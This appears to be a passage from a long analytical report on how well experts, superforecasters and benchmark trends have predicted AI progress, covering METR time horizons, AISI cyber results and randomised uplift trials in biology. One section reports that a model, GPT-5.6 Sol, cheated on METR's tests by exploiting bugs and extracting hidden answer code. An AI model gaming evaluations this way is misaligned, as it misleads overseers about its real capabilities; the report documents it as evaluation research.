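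This miss is less dramatic than it looks in percentages. According to a reader's comment beneath the institute's post, the test contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had solved one each, or three different problems between them. With 15 problems, each extra success adds almost 7 points, and a score of 5 out of 15 is consistent with an underlying success rate from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was also for the best score by any model, so one lucky run was enough to decide the outcome. The experts may have misjudged how much chance could affect the score as much as they misjudged AI progress.

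In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year on software tasks used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

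On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median forecast was already too low. For the experts' median to be right, the record would have to rise by less than 10% in the rest of the year, after more than doubling within three weeks during the survey. The experts' forecast could still prove correct, especially if METR has difficulty measuring stronger models.

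The superforecasters' median date for a model that could complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. They no longer looked like the more sceptical group on this question. Since the panel's first survey in mid-2025, they had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 more than the experts had.

Individual forecasters have also been wrong. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten forecasts made at 80% or 20% confidence, as they stood on 13 August. It judges that one of the 80% forecasts had probably already failed, though a single failure at that confidence is unremarkable. The forecast implied that AI systems would not play Pokémon, or a game of similar difficulty, as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training or hand-holding. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May after several months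 of play, and Anthropic's Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, opened a new survey for 2026. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Scoring most of the questions requires year-end data.

The investor-run State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own annual predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Because it gave no probabilities, readers cannot check the predictions for calibration or tell whether the 48% hit rate reflects bold predictions or poor ones.

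### A scenario that ran too fast

*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI systems fully automate coding in early 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the numerical predictions for 2025 in its AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

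The 65% depends on how the results are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the results were averaged first within each subject and then across subjects. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, and taking their median 84%. Averaging by subject is sensible, since seven measures of computing power are weak evidence of what the systems could do, but the figure should be reported with a range because the choice of method can change it by 19 points.

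An error in one of their graphs adds to the uncertainty, because the model trajectory they published was not the one they intended. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the intended trajectory, which makes the scenario almost exactly right by that measure, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published one.

By August 2026 the authors had raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that they had removed older predictions from the grading, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. SWE-bench, one of their worst results, therefore no longer lowered the average. Replacing old predictions with newer ones is reasonable for measuring the current pace. But some of the increase may come from the change in questions, so it does not prove that AI progress had accelerated.

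An outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favourable from the start. It concluded in autumn 2025 that reality was about a month behind the scenario. The scenario was then about six months old, so this implies progress at a little over 80% of the predicted pace, which is fairly close to the authors' own figures.

These grades measure the scenario's timetable, which its authors never claimed was their central forecast. Lifland's own median date for a superhuman AI coder was 2030, while the timelines model gave December 2028, so an overly fast scenario is weak evidence that he forecast badly. The authors have also revised their dates in both directions. They pushed them back during 2025, and then, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

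### Why forecasters missed

The sets of questions were small and overlapped, which is a good reason to doubt that experts are really better than superforecasters at forecasting AI. This is a less convincing explanation for the general underestimation of progress on benchmarks, because different people underestimated it in 2021, 2022 and 2025, on different tests. The main exception is the 2025 AI Digest reader survey, whose participants had unusually high expectations of AI.

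Self-selection may explain some of the experts' advantage. People who believe in a technology are more likely to make a career of it, so its experts will do well in forecasting contests when it advances quickly. The tournament's questions about climate technologies can help test this explanation, because those technologies advanced slowly.

| Value in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
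|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their accuracy about AI may therefore reflect optimism rather than superior knowledge, though two climate questions are too few to establish this. The experts in the two fields were also different people, and the AI researchers may have had good technical reasons for their forecasts.

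Fast trends are also hard for superforecasters because their habits suit political questions. In most of those questions the status quo survives, so starting from the base rate and adjusting cautiously works well. When benchmark scores rise steeply, the same caution produces forecasts that are too low. Steinhardt's results fit this explanation, since the superforecasters were still underestimating progress after a year in which they could have learned from their errors. By 2026, judging by their time-horizon forecasts, they had largely corrected this.

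People who know about the trend can still underestimate how much will change. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that two coding models released in late 2025 exceeded its author's expectations, and that their successors in early 2026 did so again, even though he had already seen the first pair. Similarly, people in the 2025 survey who assumed very rapid revenue growth still forecast too little.

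Extrapolating a trend can work well when the data series is consistent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best language model tested had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, and that models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate they would close the gap in about 15 months. The institute projected parity for late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028, and reported parity in July 2026, within that interval. *The copier line* (2026) disputes what the underlying scores measure, so the projection may have been right about the scores without showing that the models had become as good at forecasting as superforecasters.

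## Extrapolating dangerous capabilities from benchmark scores

Even the pooled forecasts in the 2022 tournament were no more accurate than simply extending the trend, so developers and governments have good reason to look at benchmark trends before they convene a panel of experts. But scores cannot rise above 100%, benchmarks saturate quickly, and a score of 70% gives little idea of what a system can do. Researchers have partly solved these problems, but their methods rest on assumptions that matter most for the newest systems, which are also the ones that worry people most.

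### A curve for one benchmark

A straight line through past scores eventually passes 100%, so analysts usually fit a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. They convert each score s into log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), fit a straight line to the log-odds over time, and convert that line back into scores.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 20% in January 2025 and 50% in January 2026. The log-odds of the score rose by 1.39, from −1.39 to 0. If they rise by the same amount each year, the score will be 80% in January 2027 and 94% in January 2028. A straight line through the scores would also give 80% for 2027, but an impossible 110% for 2028.

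The height of the ceiling is an assumption. If a tenth of the questions are faulty, no system can legitimately score more than 90%, and a curve with that ceiling gives forecasts of 76% and 86%. Both curves fit the two early scores perfectly, so those scores cannot show which ceiling is right.

### METR's time horizon

METR avoids the ceiling on benchmark scores by measuring the length of the tasks a system can complete, since tasks can in principle always get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR publishes updated results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

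METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate if METR has no reliable times. Each AI system then attempts each task several times. With t for the length of a task, METR finds the values of h and β that best fit the system's successes and failures in the formula

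odds of success = (h/t)^β.

When t equals h, the odds are 1, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, describes how sharply success declines as tasks get longer. Setting the odds to 4, which is an 80% chance, gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A system with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a β of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 1 hour. If β were 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

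In the second stage, METR plots the logarithm of the best systems' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. The line implies a constant doubling time, D, so a horizon of h grows to h × 2^(d/D) after d days. METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a constant yearly gain or a hyperbola. METR also considered a curve that levels off, but until growth slows, the data give almost no indication of where the curve would flatten.

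On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore does not mean that a system has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the system can work alone for two hours.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI systems either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes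 models from the easier range could overestimate how fast horizons grow afterwards.

### Testing the trend on Claude Opus 4.6

A back-test applies a forecasting rule to a period whose outcome is already known. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and METR (2026) gave it a 50% horizon of 214 minutes in January 2026, when it introduced a larger set of tasks. The same announcement included three doubling times, for trends starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024. METR measured a horizon of 719 minutes, or just under 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 182 days after GPT-5.

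| Start of trend | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 407 minutes | 43% too low |
| 2023 | 131 days | 560 minutes | 22% too low |
| 2024 | 89 days | 890 minutes | 24% too high |

The growth between the two models corresponds to a doubling time of 104 days, so the two recent trends seem to have predicted it fairly well. But this test overstates their accuracy, because METR fitted both in January 2026 using models released as late as November 2025, and that data already included much of the growth the trends were supposed to predict.

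A forecaster in August 2025 would also have started from a different number, METR's estimate at the time of 138 minutes for GPT-5, which was based on the older set of tasks. Doubling that every 196 days gives 263 minutes, little more than a third of the result for Opus 4.6. Some of this error comes from the change of tasks, because nobody measured Opus 4.6 on the old set. In March 2026, METR also fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting, and the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It is included in the 719 minutes but not in the 214 minutes.

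The outcome is too uncertain to show which trend was best. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, and all three forecasts fall within it. In a review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public and got 431 minutes. By that measure, the forecast from the slowest trend was the best.

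The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Higher horizons for recent models and lower ones for early models made the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though METR was measuring mostly the same models. Adding more data has changed the doubling time less. A chart by Dror Poleg, which uses METR's results for models up to April 2026, puts it at about 129 days since 2023.

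### One scale for many benchmarks

METR's approach requires hundreds of tasks and expensive human testers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, instead combined scores that other people had already collected. They assume that a single number can represent each model's capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale, and a slope that determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Ignoring points that models win by guessing, a simple version of the formula is

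log-odds of the score = slope × (capability − difficulty).

This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. In an invented example, models A and B score 20% and 50% on an easy benchmark, and models B and C score 10% and 50% on a hard one. If both slopes are 1, B is about 1.4 units above A and C is about 2.2 units above B, so C is about 3.6 units above A. A new benchmark can therefore replace one that is nearing saturation, if enough models have scores on both.

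Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. On their scale, the best models had improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending that trend gives a forecast of general capability. Epoch AI publishes an updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The scale can also help detect changes in the pace of progress. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic looked for such a change using the company's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted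 only about half of the improvement since then.

Epoch AI also found that several measures of AI progress accelerated around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them partly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have accelerated outside programming and mathematics. This is a serious limitation for forecasts of dangerous capabilities, because a single index could rise quickly due to mathematics scores while models improved slowly at helping a novice in a laboratory, or the reverse.

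### From release date to general ability to agent score

Forecasters can use general ability as an intermediate step in predicting a specific dangerous capability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicts scores for AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Few agent scores existed, but general measures of ability were available for many more models.

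They tried two such measures. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The other was the first principal component of the models' benchmark scores, a weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as a single number can. In the first step, they fitted a straight line to predict general ability from either release date or computing power, using only the best models. In the second, they fitted a logistic curve to predict the benchmark score from general ability, using all the models. They compared these methods with simpler ones that predicted the score directly from release date or computing power.

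Their back-test used 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks. They fitted each method to the older models and used it to predict the newer ones. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) for the best models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate step | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

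Adding a step reduced the error when the forecast started from the release date. Pimpale and colleagues chose the Elo method for their actual forecasts, although it came second, because ratings were available for nearly all the leading models. Some of the back-test periods lasted only two months, so the results give little indication of how large the errors would be after a year.

They made separate forecasts for a simple set-up, with basic tools and no special tuning, and for the best public set-ups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple set-up and 62% with the best public one. The table compares their forecasts for January 2026 with the end-of-2025 results that Epoch AI used to grade the AI Digest survey.

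| Benchmark | Forecast, simple set-up | Forecast, best set-up | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The forecast for the best set-ups was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The RE-Bench result was far above the forecast, but the two are not strictly comparable because the forecast relied on tests in which METR had made little effort to get the best out of the models. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the human expert baseline of 1 on RE-Bench in about December 2026. Agents had passed it a year earlier, which was still within the forecast's 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033.

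The forecasters had warned that their forecasts might be too low because the method did not account for models that use more computing power on each answer. That may explain the errors on Cybench and RE-Bench. Another likely cause of the Cybench error is that few people had yet tried to build good tools for the benchmark. The best public scores therefore understated the models' ability, and the forecasts were extrapolated from those scores.

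The method did about as well as the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey, who made their forecasts around the same time. Their median forecasts were slightly further off than the method's on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but much closer on RE-Bench. Both the enthusiasts and the method badly underestimated scores on Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark.

### Doubling times for cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, applies the time-horizon method to cybersecurity. In November 2025 it first estimated that models' cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on the trend since late 2024 at 80% success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends.

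These revisions change forecasts considerably. In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. After a year of growth, that horizon would be 45 minutes with the first doubling time and 94 minutes with the second. A government planning its defences in late 2025 would therefore have expected a horizon about half as long as it would have expected in February, and even the February forecast would soon have looked too low.

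AISI left out each model in turn to check whether the February trend depended on any one of them. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This supports the estimate for past models, but it did not help predict the next two, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because leaving out old models cannot reveal a later change in the trend. AISI says it is unclear whether these two are isolated exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

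The exact time horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are also hard to establish. AISI had only six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. When a model almost never fails the longest tasks, analysts cannot tell how much longer a task would have to be for the model to fail.

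AISI has harder tests, called cyber ranges, in which a model attacks a simulated company network that has no active defences. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Two ranges are too few to estimate a time horizon, so the trend line excludes the tests that most resemble a real attack.

### When the tests stop working

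METR has the same shortage of long tasks. Its set of 228 tasks included 31 that would take a person at least eight hours, and it had timed human testers on only five of those. METR (2026) described even this enlarged set as nearly saturated in a progress report for February 2026, and it now calls any measured horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

Near saturation, the easiest tasks can determine the headline figure. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, this improvement lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve fits occasional failures on very easy tasks poorly. These failures make the curve shallower, so it stays above 50% up to longer task lengths. With few failures on long tasks to constrain the curve, the 50% point can move a long way.

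Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The curve that best predicted results on unseen tasks used the same slope for every model and put Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over eight hours. Errors in estimated task lengths probably exaggerate the longest horizons too. METR's rough correction for these errors would reduce the standard estimate for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%.

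Cheating caused a worse problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model exploited bugs in the tests and used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
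|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting every attempt in which a model cheats as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

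Extending the three trends from Opus 4.6 to late June gives forecasts of about 20, 25 and 36 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of all three if cheating counts as failure, but beat them all if METR discards the attempts in which the model cheated. Whether progress seems to have slowed down or sped up therefore depends on how METR treats cheating.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. This was a sensible use of the available evidence, but METR was relying partly on the trend to judge a model whose result should have been a test of that trend.

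Contamination, in which test questions or answers leak into a model's training data, is harder to spot. The public tasks that METR removed for its recalculation included five from RE-Bench. On four of these, Opus 4.6 had success rates of 86% to 100%, compared with 0% to 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 may simply be good at this kind of optimisation problem. Even if every result is genuine, a few tasks accounted for almost all of a nearly five-hour difference in the model's horizon.

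Results also depend on tools and effort, as Pimpale and colleagues found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To keep its cyber results comparable over time, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. On its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. The trend therefore shows how fast models are improving under a fixed token limit, and a determined attacker could use many more tokens.

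METR released a new set of tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

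### The judgements inside a curve

Extrapolation takes little work once the scores exist. METR also publishes its data and code, so outsiders can rerun the analysis to check how much its conclusions depend on its choices, which is not possible with an expert panel.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human completion times would affect the trend. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between human testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number moves the line up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 131 days, an error of 2.3 times changes the date on which a system reaches a given horizon by only about five months. The slope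 could be biased, however, if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled testers, because the longest tasks would then appear shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

Trends are therefore better at showing how fast capabilities are growing than whether a particular model has crossed a capability threshold. Even the estimated speed depends on where the analyst starts the trend. Suppose a government wants to know when a system will have a 50% horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the three doubling times give January 2027, June 2027 and February 2028. An analyst who starts the trend in 2024 rather than 2019 is assuming that reasoning models permanently changed the pace. The fitted line cannot show whether they did, and the usual interval around a single trend does not include this uncertainty.

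The most important judgement is which tasks to include, and this cannot be decided by formula. METR (2026), in a note by one of the method's main developers, acknowledges that many people overstate the precision of its time horizons and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, arguing that the results tell us almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or cause a disaster, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human testers are a small and biased sample. METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its own research found that agents do worse on messier work. Witkin's conclusion still seems too strong, because a steep rise in performance on consistent tasks is evidence that systems are improving, even if it does not show how useful they are at work.

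The larger worry is that the gap between test tasks and real work may be growing. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. The comparison covers only a few months and uses little data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has not published the same kind of detail. But if Naam is right, a forecaster could predict the next benchmark result accurately and still be badly wrong about when AI will automate research.

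Experts may therefore be most useful before anyone fits a curve. A security professional can choose tasks that resemble the hardest parts of a real attack and identify which ones a defended network would make much harder. For biological risks, a virologist would have to start almost from scratch, because METR's and AISI's horizons cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, but not laboratory work.

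## Forecasts checked against randomized trials

A randomised trial comes much closer than benchmark trends or expert panels to settling what a novice could do in a laboratory with a model's help. Participants are randomly given access to the model or not, so any difference in success too large to be luck must come from that access. This difference is the uplift, which forecasters otherwise have to infer from benchmark scores or experts' guesses. If researchers collect forecasts from benchmarks and experts before the results are known, the trial is a fair test of both.

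### The Active Site laboratory trial

The largest such trial in biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* ("LLM" stands for large language model). The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with a fully equipped laboratory but almost no instructions. Three of their five tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and producing a harmless virus) formed the core of the trial because together they stand in for the skills needed to make a virus from scratch.

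The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models were the best that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered in mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with the companies' safety filters removed. GPT-5 was also available in the last two weeks. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

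Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with language models and five without, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models cutting novices' chances of success to about a quarter, or with models more than doubling them.

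The cell culture result comes closest to showing uplift. If the models made no difference, a lead at least this large would appear about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the group with models led 79.7% to 62.5%, and a lead at least that large would appear by chance 2.5% of the time. But excluding dropouts weakens the protection against bias that random assignment provides. The group with models also finished cell culture about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

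In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a modest one.

One reason is that the researchers expected far more people to succeed. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. With the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, or a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have needed roughly 440 people per group to have the planned 90% chance of detecting that rise.

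### What 77 forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column below divides the success rate with language models by the rate without them. For the forecasts, this ratio is only a rough guide to the expected uplift, because the two medians may come from different people.

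| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, mainly because they overestimated novices who had no AI help. The internet-only result has a 95% interval from about 3% to 14%, which includes the superforecasters' 8% but not the virologists' 30%. This casts doubt on whether virologists can be trusted to know where unaided beginners get stuck. They may have been thinking of their own students, who have usually chosen laboratory work and can ask someone for help. The trial's planners made a similar mistake even after consulting experts and running pilot tests.

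The virologists look more accurate on the ratio of novices' success rates with and without a language model. Their medians imply the lowest of the three forecast ratios, almost exactly the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues' combined analysis estimates for the core tasks. But the interval around that estimate runs from 0.69 to 2.35, which includes all three forecasts. The trial therefore shows clearly that forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed with a language model. It is much weaker evidence that they overestimated how much a model multiplies a novice's chances.

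The differences between the groups of forecasters are also uncertain. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with all the experts. None of the four comparisons reached statistical significance at the usual standard of p < 0.05.

| Comparison | p-value, internet only | p-value, with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists and everyone else | 0.179 | 0.065 |
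| Superforecasters and all experts | 0.727 | 0.239 |

Parry and colleagues also drew many new random samples from the answers, a method called bootstrapping. In more than 75% of these samples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest. They call this ordering robust, but that seems too strong because up to a quarter of the samples may have produced a different one.

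A ranking of respondents on 12 questions about the trial gives better evidence that the groups differed. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If the groups were equally good, the chance of no virologist being in the top 15 would be about 1.5%. But the cutoff of 15 was arbitrary, and the researchers had tried others.

Respondents also estimated the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. "Human-caused" included laboratory accidents. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 respondents answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, it fell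 from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The estimates were also closer together the second time. The trial may have resolved some disagreements, but respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, and that alone can make estimates converge.

These revisions are small for such a surprising result, but they are consistent with how respondents thought the risk worked. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, respondents raised their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. By their estimates, a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the risk, presumably because an outbreak depends on much more than a novice's laboratory skill.

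### Novices working on a computer

A second study from early 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), found much more uplift. The researchers gave 57 novices questions and problems from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models did better than those without on seven of the eight. The exception was a virology design problem for which everyone received the key research paper, so the models had less to add.

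Language models raised novices' accuracy in the study from about 5% to a little over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The study's headline figure is that novices became 4.16 times more accurate, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The effect is large, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1. The laboratory trial's odds ratio for the core tasks is 0.78, with an interval from about 0.2 to 3.0. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce.

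The type of task can explain why the two studies' results differ, but the choice of models cannot, because both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. A novice at a computer can score a point by copying a correct answer from the screen. In the laboratory, the novice had to recognise good advice, choose the right materials and carry out the work correctly, and failing one core task meant missing the main target. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

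The computer study has a weaker design. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes both studies as randomised trials, but ten of the computer study's participants alternated between working with and without language models in a fixed order. Those ten did all the written and multiple-choice tasks. Alternating does allow each person's results with and without the models to be compared, and bias seems unlikely to account for the whole effect.

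Novices with language models also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert results. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving laboratory problems, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no language models, so the scores do not show that the novices were better virologists. On most of the benchmarks, the best model alone scored higher than the novices using it.

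### Experienced programmers

In early 2025, METR ran a trial relevant to a different dangerous capability, the automation of AI research. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

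| Who estimated | Expected change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Actual result | 19% more |

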